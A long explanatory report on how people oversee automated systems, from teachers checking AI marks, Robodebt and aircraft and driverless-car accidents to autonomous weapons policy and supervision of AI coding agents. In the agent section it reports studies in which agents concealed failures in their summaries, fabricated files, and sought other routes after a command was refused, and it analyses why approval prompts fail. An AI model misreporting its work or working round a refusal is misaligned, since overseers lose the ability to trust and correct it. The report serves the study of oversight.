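Reviewers may also be worse at correcting wrong decisions that hurt the person being judged than those that hurt others. *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10 given to a pupil's work. A list beside the work stated which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, for which the fair mark was 8, and others saw work with only one, for which it was 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had.

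| | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Mark too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left harsh marks further from the fair mark when they believed an AI, rather than a colleague, had given them. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the extra distance was 0.30 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22 percent of the distance under the "colleague" label. The label made no clear difference for lenient marks.

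The existing mark seems to have mattered more than who gave it. Teachers who changed nothing would have been 3 points out. Those who thought they were checking a colleague's mark were still nearly 1.4 points out on average, even though they only had to count to find the fair mark. They had little at stake, since the reward was a 50-cent donation to charity, and they might have been more careful with a real pupil. But real marking has no list of correct answers to make the error obvious.

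Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology showed the clearest deference to the harsh AI, although the differences between groups are uncertain. But in the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who knew more about machine learning followed the AI less. So an employer can't tell how someone will review an AI's output from their enthusiasm for technology.

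A wrong refusal in a benefits office is the equivalent of a harsh mark. An office that plants errors to test its staff should plant equal numbers of wrong refusals and wrong approvals, and report the catch rate for each. If the rates were combined, an officer who catches 80 percent of wrong approvals but only 40 percent of wrong refusals would appear to catch 60 percent of the planted errors.

### Robodebt

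Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, went wrong even though the error was simple enough for any staff member to understand. The government used software, with no machine learning, to compare the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their tax records, and demanded money back when the two disagreed. A Royal Commission published an account of the failure in 2023.

Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the software divided the annual figure by 26. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The software would spread the A$26,000 total over the whole year as A$1,000 a fortnight, and the student would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The method works only for people with steady earnings, and many people claim benefits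 because their earnings are not steady. The department could have exposed this before launch by testing the method on a few hundred finished cases in which staff had already worked out the true debt from payslips.

In late 2014 government lawyers advised that the law did not allow debts based on averaging in this way, but the proposal sent to ministers indicated that no new legislation was needed. Ministers could have stopped the scheme at this point if the rules had required the proposal to include the legal advice itself, not a summary by the department that wanted the scheme. The proposal promised large savings, so the people writing the summary had a strong reason to leave out bad news. After ministers approved it, the May 2015 budget included more than A$1.5 billion in expected savings.

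Before Robodebt, staff investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt instead sent recipients letters asking them to explain the discrepancies, sometimes for jobs they had held several years earlier. If they did not reply or could no longer find their payslips, the software used their average income. The number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Blocking any debt based only on average income would have prevented most of the harm. Staff would have had to get the pay records or drop the case, which would also have limited reviews to the number they could check.

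Officers could see from the files that the scheme was charging people money they did not owe. One of them, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of the department in early 2017 describing the errors in detail, but the scheme continued. Performance targets rewarded staff for closing cases, and officers who looked for old payslips closed fewer. More training would have achieved little, because Taylor already understood the problem. She needed someone to report to outside her line of management who had the power to suspend the scheme, and her colleagues needed targets that counted a cancelled debt as finished work. The department could also have had auditors recalculate 100 random debts a month and publish how many were wrong.

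From March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several Robodebt cases that a person's average income did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change its method. It corrected those cases but kept sending the same demands to other people, who could not learn of the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Reopening a case should include looking for others with the same fault. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) says that repeated successful appeals should lead to remediation, not only individual corrections. A stricter rule would have suited Robodebt. Once a tribunal rejected a method, the department would have 28 days to appeal and could not collect debts that depended on the method until it won.

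Instead the scheme lasted until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It later refunded what it had collected, but the Royal Commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

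## Aviation, road vehicles and weapons

Pilots, drivers and missile crews may have only seconds to decide, so they need to understand the automation before anything goes wrong. A benefits officer who doubts a debt, by contrast, can ask for payslips and decide the following week. Gaube and colleagues treat handover, in which a person takes over from a failing system, as the least demanding aim of oversight, but add that a safe handover requires enough situational awareness. That awareness can be very hard to achieve in a fast-moving vehicle.

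### Situational awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

The psychologist Mica Endsley divides situational awareness into three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. A pilot perceives that the airspeed is falling, understands that the wings are close to losing lift, and predicts that the aircraft will drop unless the nose goes down.

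People who only watch a system tend to lose this awareness, which makes them slower and less accurate when they have to take over. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make driving navigation decisions with an expert system that later failed. People who had worked with full automation had perceived the information about as well as those who had made the decisions themselves, but they understood less of what it meant and took longer to recover. Recording where operators look would therefore miss much of the problem. Endsley tests awareness by freezing a simulator without warning, blanking the screens and asking operators what is happening and what will happen next.

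Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained why better automation can leave operators less prepared to take over. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest moments, with less practice, because the machine does the routine work that used to maintain the skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training. An airline that cuts manual flying practice because its autopilots have become reliable is doing the opposite.

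### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacks the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, stalled and hit the Atlantic 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

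The 2012 final report by France's accident investigators, the BEA, found that the crew had information about the mode. The other co-pilot even read out the words "alternate law", but neither co-pilot acted as though the aircraft could now stall. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the crew never mentioned it. The warning then became misleading, because the software treated very low speed readings as invalid and silenced the alarm. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the alarm came back.

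The co-pilots had not practised manual flying at high altitude or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. They needed to connect a mode's name with what their hands should do, which a longer manual would not have taught them. The display was also part of the problem, because it did not directly show the angle at which the wings met the air. The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring an indicator for this angle.

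### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX, could push the plane's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor was wrong. The captain countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times without knowing what was causing them. The crash killed 189 people.

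Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the symptoms as a known fault, a runaway tail motor, and switch the motor off. The assumption had some basis, because a crew had done that on the same aircraft the day before, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. But a US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. In its safety analysis, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. The company also had a commercial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

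Telling pilots about MCAS was not enough either. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines the procedure for switching off the motor. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used it, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

The two cases call for different remedies. The Air France pilots knew the name of the mode but needed practice in what it meant. The Lion Air pilots needed to know that MCAS existed and, above all, needed a system that one faulty sensor could not activate. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors, limits MCAS to one activation per event and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA also required simulator training before pilots could fly the MAX again. The redesign probably did more for safety than the training, because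 it reduced how much a pilot has to work out in ten seconds.

### Europe's levels of AI in aviation

Neither aircraft used machine learning, which can be harder for a pilot to predict than fixed rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how it shares work with people. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA describes four broad levels, starting with Level 0 for information that involves no decision. It also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." EASA's 2024 concept paper divides the higher levels further and gives detailed guidance on Levels 1 and 2.

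| Level | What the AI does | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what a person perceives or analyses | A clear display; ordinary interface rules mostly suffice |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Enough explanation to judge the advice |
| 2A | Carries out agreed tasks under a person's direction | Also, knowledge of who is doing what, and a way to take tasks back |
| 2B | Works jointly with a person and can renegotiate who does what | Also, a shared picture of the situation, and a way to discuss it |
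| 3 | Decides and acts with little or no supervision | Mostly understanding by those who design, approve and monitor it |

The last row is an inference from the division of work, because the concept paper leaves detailed guidance on Level 3 for later. The need for explanation increases with autonomy while a person shares the decision. When nobody in the cockpit can act on an explanation, engineers and investigators need it instead.

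The concept paper also asks developers to decide when an explanation should appear, based on the task's urgency. A system that recommends a diversion an hour ahead can list the weather, fuel and runway data behind its advice. A collision warning can show little more than which way to go, so pilots must learn before the flight when such warnings are unreliable. Training should also depend on the system's level. A pilot using Level 1B advice should practise rejecting bad suggestions, while one working with a Level 2 system should also practise resuming a task halfway through.

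These levels are now moving from guidance into rules. EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA says it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA's rulemaking document lists the regulations on aircrew and on air traffic controller licensing among those affected. Binding training duties are therefore more likely to come from the second stage, and an airline buying an AI assistant now has to write much of its own training course.

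### The Uber crash in Arizona

A test driver in an automated car has Bainbridge's problem in an extreme form, with hours of watching and then perhaps a second to act. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
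|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected an object and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | It changed the classification several times, discarding the object's previous path each time |
| 1.2 seconds | It identified a collision it could not avoid, and a built-in delay of one second began |
| 0.2 seconds | An alert sounded and the car began to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver took the wheel |

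Uber had added the delay so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on the person behind the wheel to step in. The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour. It first detected Herzberg when it was more than 100 metres away, but alerted the driver when it was less than four metres from her. An earlier warning of an unidentified object ahead might have made the driver look back at the road, although drivers would have learned to ignore such warnings if they were frequent.

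The driver had been looking at a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about automation complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber.

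### How long drivers need

Drivers of ordinary cars with automated driving also need time to take over. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a request to take over, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded more slowly if they were holding a device, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

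An average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety limit, because the drivers who are slowest to take control are the most likely to crash. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. When they had been reading, the drivers took about 3 to 21 seconds, with a median of 6. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 200 metres in 6 seconds and 700 metres in 21. The drivers had no reason to hurry, so some of the slowest would presumably be faster in an emergency.

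Drivers who quickly take over from an automated car may still respond badly. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. With less time, drivers reacted sooner but braked more and checked the neighbouring lane less. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in a 2014 simulator study that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A hand on the wheel after three seconds is therefore weak evidence that the driver understands the situation.

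The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping partly accounts for this. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must eventually stop itself, but it must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to do so. Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to respond, but some will still be working out what is happening. A car that can stop safely on its own protects those drivers better than a longer wait would.

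### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Waymo, which runs the largest American driverless taxi service, divides the work between the car and remote assistants. The car steers and brakes at all times. When its software can't determine something, such as which way to go around a closed lane, it sends camera images and a question to an assistant, who answers or suggests a path. The software can reject the suggestion. The car has current measurements of its surroundings, and the assistant adds common knowledge, such as what a police officer's gesture means.

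This arrangement avoids the worst of the out-of-the-loop problem because nobody has to take the wheel within three seconds, but it requires a car that can wait safely for an answer. Remote driving, in which a person steers over the network, is much more demanding because the driver sees everything after a delay and can't feel the road.

The remote assistant can still be wrong, and a short question gives them little context for noticing a mistake. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus's warning signals were active. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Waymo could test for such errors by planting questions with known answers, as airports test screeners with projected threats. It could also have the car wait for a second opinion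 when the car's sensors suggest the answer is wrong.

A shared team of assistants can also run out of capacity. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is enough when problems are rare and unrelated. But when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many cars sent confirmation requests at once, a backlog formed, and cars stood still in the road. The cars already had a rule for dark traffic lights, so Waymo could reduce the load by having them send fewer requests. A deployer should plan staffing for peak demand as well as average demand.

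### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Weapon systems also face opponents who try to deceive them. The main U.S. policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow the people in charge to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

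The directive is unusually specific about how to make sure people understand the weapons they use. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and procedures. They must review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's functions and limits in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. The screen must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, show the system's status, and give clear steps for switching functions on and off. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or prompt the operator for input before continuing.

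A US Defense Department directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. At the second review, the officials check that the displays and training have been shown to work. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or setting requires a new review. The directive exempts some defensive weapons that operators supervise, including those that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects, not people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews in urgent cases. The exempt weapons still need testing and trained operators, but they are among the weapons that give operators the least time to react.

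The directive has never required a person to approve each shot, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the aim as adopting AI faster while keeping systems controllable and accountability clear. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary to warn against a rewrite that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' judgement. The deadline fell in early September, according to the Washington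 Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the latest public one.

### Human judgement at high tempo

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away. The missile would arrive in 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, or in 28 seconds at 900 metres per second. If six of the faster missiles arrived together, an officer who had to approve each shot would have less than five seconds per shot. That is too little time to investigate a radar track, so the officer would either approve shots without checking them or lose the ship.

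Defenders of autonomy reply that people can exercise judgement earlier. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the American government argued that judgement over force does not require manual control of the weapon, as long as people decide how, when, where and why to use it. The captain decides whether to switch on the defences, in which direction and against what kind of object. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS adds that human operators can't keep up with the data and the pace of decisions in drone warfare. One small attack drone in Ukraine can occupy three to six people. CSIS wants the directive to cover the software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, and wants the armed forces to review that software's failures after each mission. It also expects an enemy that accepts fewer limits to learn faster.

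Critics answer that a decision made in advance can go out of date. A street that was empty when the commander activated the weapon may be full of people an hour later. They also doubt that vague wording will be an effective limit under military pressure. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous, and noted that dozens of countries wanted a treaty against weapons without meaningful human control. The term "appropriate" is certainly open to interpretation. Other governments have not settled the matter either. British policy uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal.

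Operators who formally supervise a weapon may add little safety if their training hasn't prepared them to doubt it. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile. The battery's operators had the power to hold fire, but only about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that their training had focused on generic threats instead of threats specific to Iraq or how to recognise false alarms.

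Much of this disagreement depends on whether the facts that justified activating the weapon will still be true when it fires. They usually will be when a ship defends itself against missiles for ten minutes over open sea, where few civilian objects resemble the target. Software that picks out people in a city for a week may fire after those facts have changed, and if the commander can't foresee whom it will select, no display can make up for that. The directive's limits on time and area therefore matter more than its phrase about judgement, but it sets no maximum for either.

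A bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June would make the requirement more concrete. It calls for human supervision, a means of stopping an engagement, manual fallback, records of how systems selected targets, and a database of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The database would be especially useful because outsiders have little evidence of how often supervisors catch a weapon's errors. But the bill would rely on a testing office to check the systems, and the Pentagon proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The House version is less detailed, and Liang wrote that it was uncertain whether the text would pass.

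### Preparing for the seconds that matter

Pilots, drivers and weapon crews benefit from **simulator training** if it includes surprises. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). The pilots responded well to emergencies presented as in their regular tests, but more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. A crew that knows a stall exercise is coming practises the manoeuvre but not how to recognise a stall. Instructors should vary the timing and the fault, and include sessions in which the correct response is to leave the automation alone.

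**Mode displays** should show people what has changed for them. A pilot who reads "stall protection lost" learns what the aircraft will no longer do, while "alternate law" names a software state. A car should show just as plainly who is responsible for steering. Designers can test a display by freezing the simulator and asking what the system will do in the next ten seconds if nobody touches it.

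**Limits on operating conditions** work best when the software enforces them. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing the road, the NTSB found that the car let drivers use Autopilot on roads Tesla had not designed it for. It recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to suitable conditions. Weapons need the same kind of limits. Just Security warns that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment, and a software limit holds even if a commander misunderstands the term.

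The right **safe default** depends on what the machine is doing. Stopping is usually possible for a car but not for an aircraft in flight, and if a ship's defences hold fire, a missile may get through. Even stopping takes some understanding of the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Cruise's engineers had designed that default for situations where nobody was under the car. Developers should therefore list the situations in which a default would do harm, and test whether the system can recognise them, before relying on the default to replace a person who has no time to think.

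## Software agents and other AI work too long to read in full

An engineer who supervises a software agent may have all afternoon to review its work, rather than the seconds a missile crew may have to judge one decision, but the agent makes more decisions than anyone can follow. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps. The agent may take hundreds of steps and write thousands of lines of code to add one feature to a program. At 300 lines an hour, a careful reader would need ten hours to read a 3,000-line change.

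The person responsible therefore sees mostly the agent's own summary, which can be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures in their reports, for example by fabricating a file or using another source in place of an unavailable one. When several agents share the work, one may also fail to pass on information that another needs.

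### Approval prompts

The usual safeguard is to ask the user for approval before the agent acts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, did this by default before running a command or changing a file. But a user who has approved forty harmless commands has little reason to read the next one closely.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these prompts. Like an override rate, that figure is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are harmless. The article also describes a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a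 session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers were also working on a practice project, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people guarding their own company's database would probably do better. Still, one would expect automation bias to produce a drop like this over a session.

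Anthropic found that users had turned off permission prompts from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

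*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that refusing a command may not be enough, because agents look for another way to finish the task. The user should therefore also tell the agent what it must not do by other means.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the user must approve actions manually again. Someone who has not been following the work must then judge the agent's most unusual commands, which is the out-of-the-loop problem that pilots and drivers face.

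Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections may be matters of taste, but they suggest that people engage more with one proposal in plain language than with a hundred separate commands.

### How supervising agents may erode the skill it needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising current agents makes people worse at supervising them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). In their account, an agent produces plans, commands and messages faster than anyone can read them, so people rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. People also gradually lose the skill to judge the work because they no longer do it themselves. Developers may then train the next version on people's approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour output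 that is easy to approve, which makes careless approval even more likely.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention fades within a session. The evidence for lost skill comes largely from research on other kinds of work, including medicine, and from developers' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

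They want developers to save people's attention for decisions that need it. An agent could show all its changes together once it has finished a logical unit of work and software has checked whatever needs no judgement. Before a consequential step, the user would have to verify something specific, or record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers would provide breaks, rotate staff, plant errors, have people regularly do the work unaided, and drop targets that reward sheer output. They should also compare agents' summaries with the raw logs, which software can partly do.

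Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, and they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance. Some of their other remedies slow the work down. Showing changes in batches is the easiest to recommend because it interrupts people less often.

### Checking the result instead of the steps

An engineer could reply that nobody needs to follow an agent's steps if they can check the result. A manager doesn't watch an accountant type, and a customer can test a bridge without knowing the order in which the builders tightened the bolts. If this is right, losing track of the steps matters much less than Mitchell and colleagues fear.

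They answer that reviewing outputs misses errors, and that an agent can do damage while working that even a perfect final program would not undo, such as deleting a file or sending private data to the wrong place. But an organisation can prevent much of this damage by confining the agent to a separate copy of the system, with no real customer data and no outside connection. The engineer then has to judge only what leaves the copy. How well that works depends on whether anyone can check the output without understanding how it was made.

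### What programmers understand of AI-written code

The most direct way to check a program is to read it, and people read code better if they wrote it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short piece of code by hand and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted faults in both pieces and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked the participants to find the faults without AI.

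| Code | Faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The AI cut average programming time from 24.7 to 14.5 minutes, which far outweighed the extra half-minute spent looking for faults. But participants missed 20 percent of the faults in AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5 percent in code they wrote themselves, and they did not use the time saved to do more testing. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done". Each task involved a single short method, and several participants expected the difference to grow with larger programs. Someone who reviews an agent's work after reading only the summary is probably closer to the last row of the table, where a third of the faults went unnoticed.

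AI can also stop people from learning what they need to know to review code. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment, carried out through an Anthropic fellowship programme, in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic. The paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, which could be chance.

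Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the chatbot. Four people who left all the coding to it averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent and took just two and a half minutes longer. Two who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the higher scores may reflect more curious programmers rather than a better way of using the chatbot.

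In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, either with an agent that edits files directly or with a chatbot that gave only general advice and snippets of up to five lines. The agent's users built more accurate games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Those who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78 percent on these questions, compared with 62 percent for those who let changes through automatically. The students who accepted changes file by file had also known more to begin with, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average. Later, when everyone had to extend their game without the agent, the two groups did about equally well, because the agent's users started from better code, which made up for understanding it less.

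Although some trials find that AI harms learning, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. An employer can encourage programmers to ask for explanations by having them explain a change to a colleague before merging it.

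### Tests, specifications and staged release

Automated tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. They can cover thousands of cases in a minute, but only cases that somebody thought of. If the agent writes the tests as well as the code, one misunderstanding can affect both. For example, if the agent misreads a rule and ends a benefit on a child's birthday instead of the day after, its test will expect the wrong date too. Somebody else should write the most important tests and keep some of them where the agent can't read them.

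A written specification, agreed before the agent starts, gives people a standard for checking whether those tests are right. It is also much shorter than the code, and a benefits officer who can't program can correct it. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people will take this kind of document seriously. It doesn't guarantee the right software, because the agent may depart from it, and people often discover what they wanted only when they see working software that does the wrong thing. The specification and the tests therefore need to change together.

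Staged release means giving the new version to a small share of users first and watching for trouble. It can reveal faults that nobody imagined, but rare ones will often escape. If a fault affects one payment in 10,000 and the first stage covers 2,000 payments, the chance of seeing it even once is about 18 percent:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.18

The method also uses real people as test subjects, so it suits faults that staff can quickly notice and put right.

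Combined, these checks can replace much of the reading. But someone still has to understand how the program's main parts fit together, so they can repair it when it fails and the agent's fix doesn't work.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

Checking results works best in mathematics, because a computer can check an entire proof. Mathematicians and AI systems can write theorems and proofs in Lean, a programming language designed for the purpose. A program within Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails. People have to trust the kernel, regardless of who found the proof or how, but it is small enough for experts to inspect and rewrite independently.

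People can know that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November 2026 Anthropic models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading the proof at 300 lines an hour would take one person 36 years of full-time work.

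But people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Lean's conventions can differ from those on paper. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a carelessly translated formula may express a different claim. The statement's assumptions may also contradict each other, which makes the theorem easy to prove but useless. A good precaution is for two people to translate the statement separately and then use Lean to prove that their versions are equivalent.

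The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which an AI system proved in 2026, shows how little reading this can take. It concerns polynomials whose variables are 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the average squared change in the polynomial's value when that variable flips. In 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, for example, flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The other variables' influences are 0.02 or less. If v is the variance of the polynomial's values and d is its degree, the conjecture was that some variable always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many variables there are. It follows that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer.

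PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), an announcement by the startup Physical Superintelligence, states that the company's system had a complete proof on the third day of a run and that Lean accepted it. In the paper of the same title, Turturean (2026) proves the main theorem for variables that are −1 or 1. The original conjecture used 0 and 1, so Turturean quotes it in full and restates the result in those terms, with an influence of at least (v/d)⁷. A reader who compares these few paragraphs with the Lean statement can be confident that the conjecture is true without following the other fifty-odd pages.

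### Why mathematicians read the proof anyway

Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). His reasons for believing it were that Lean had certified it and that human experts had gone over it and understood it. A mistaken attempt at a proof in 2019 had shown that the problem could fool people.

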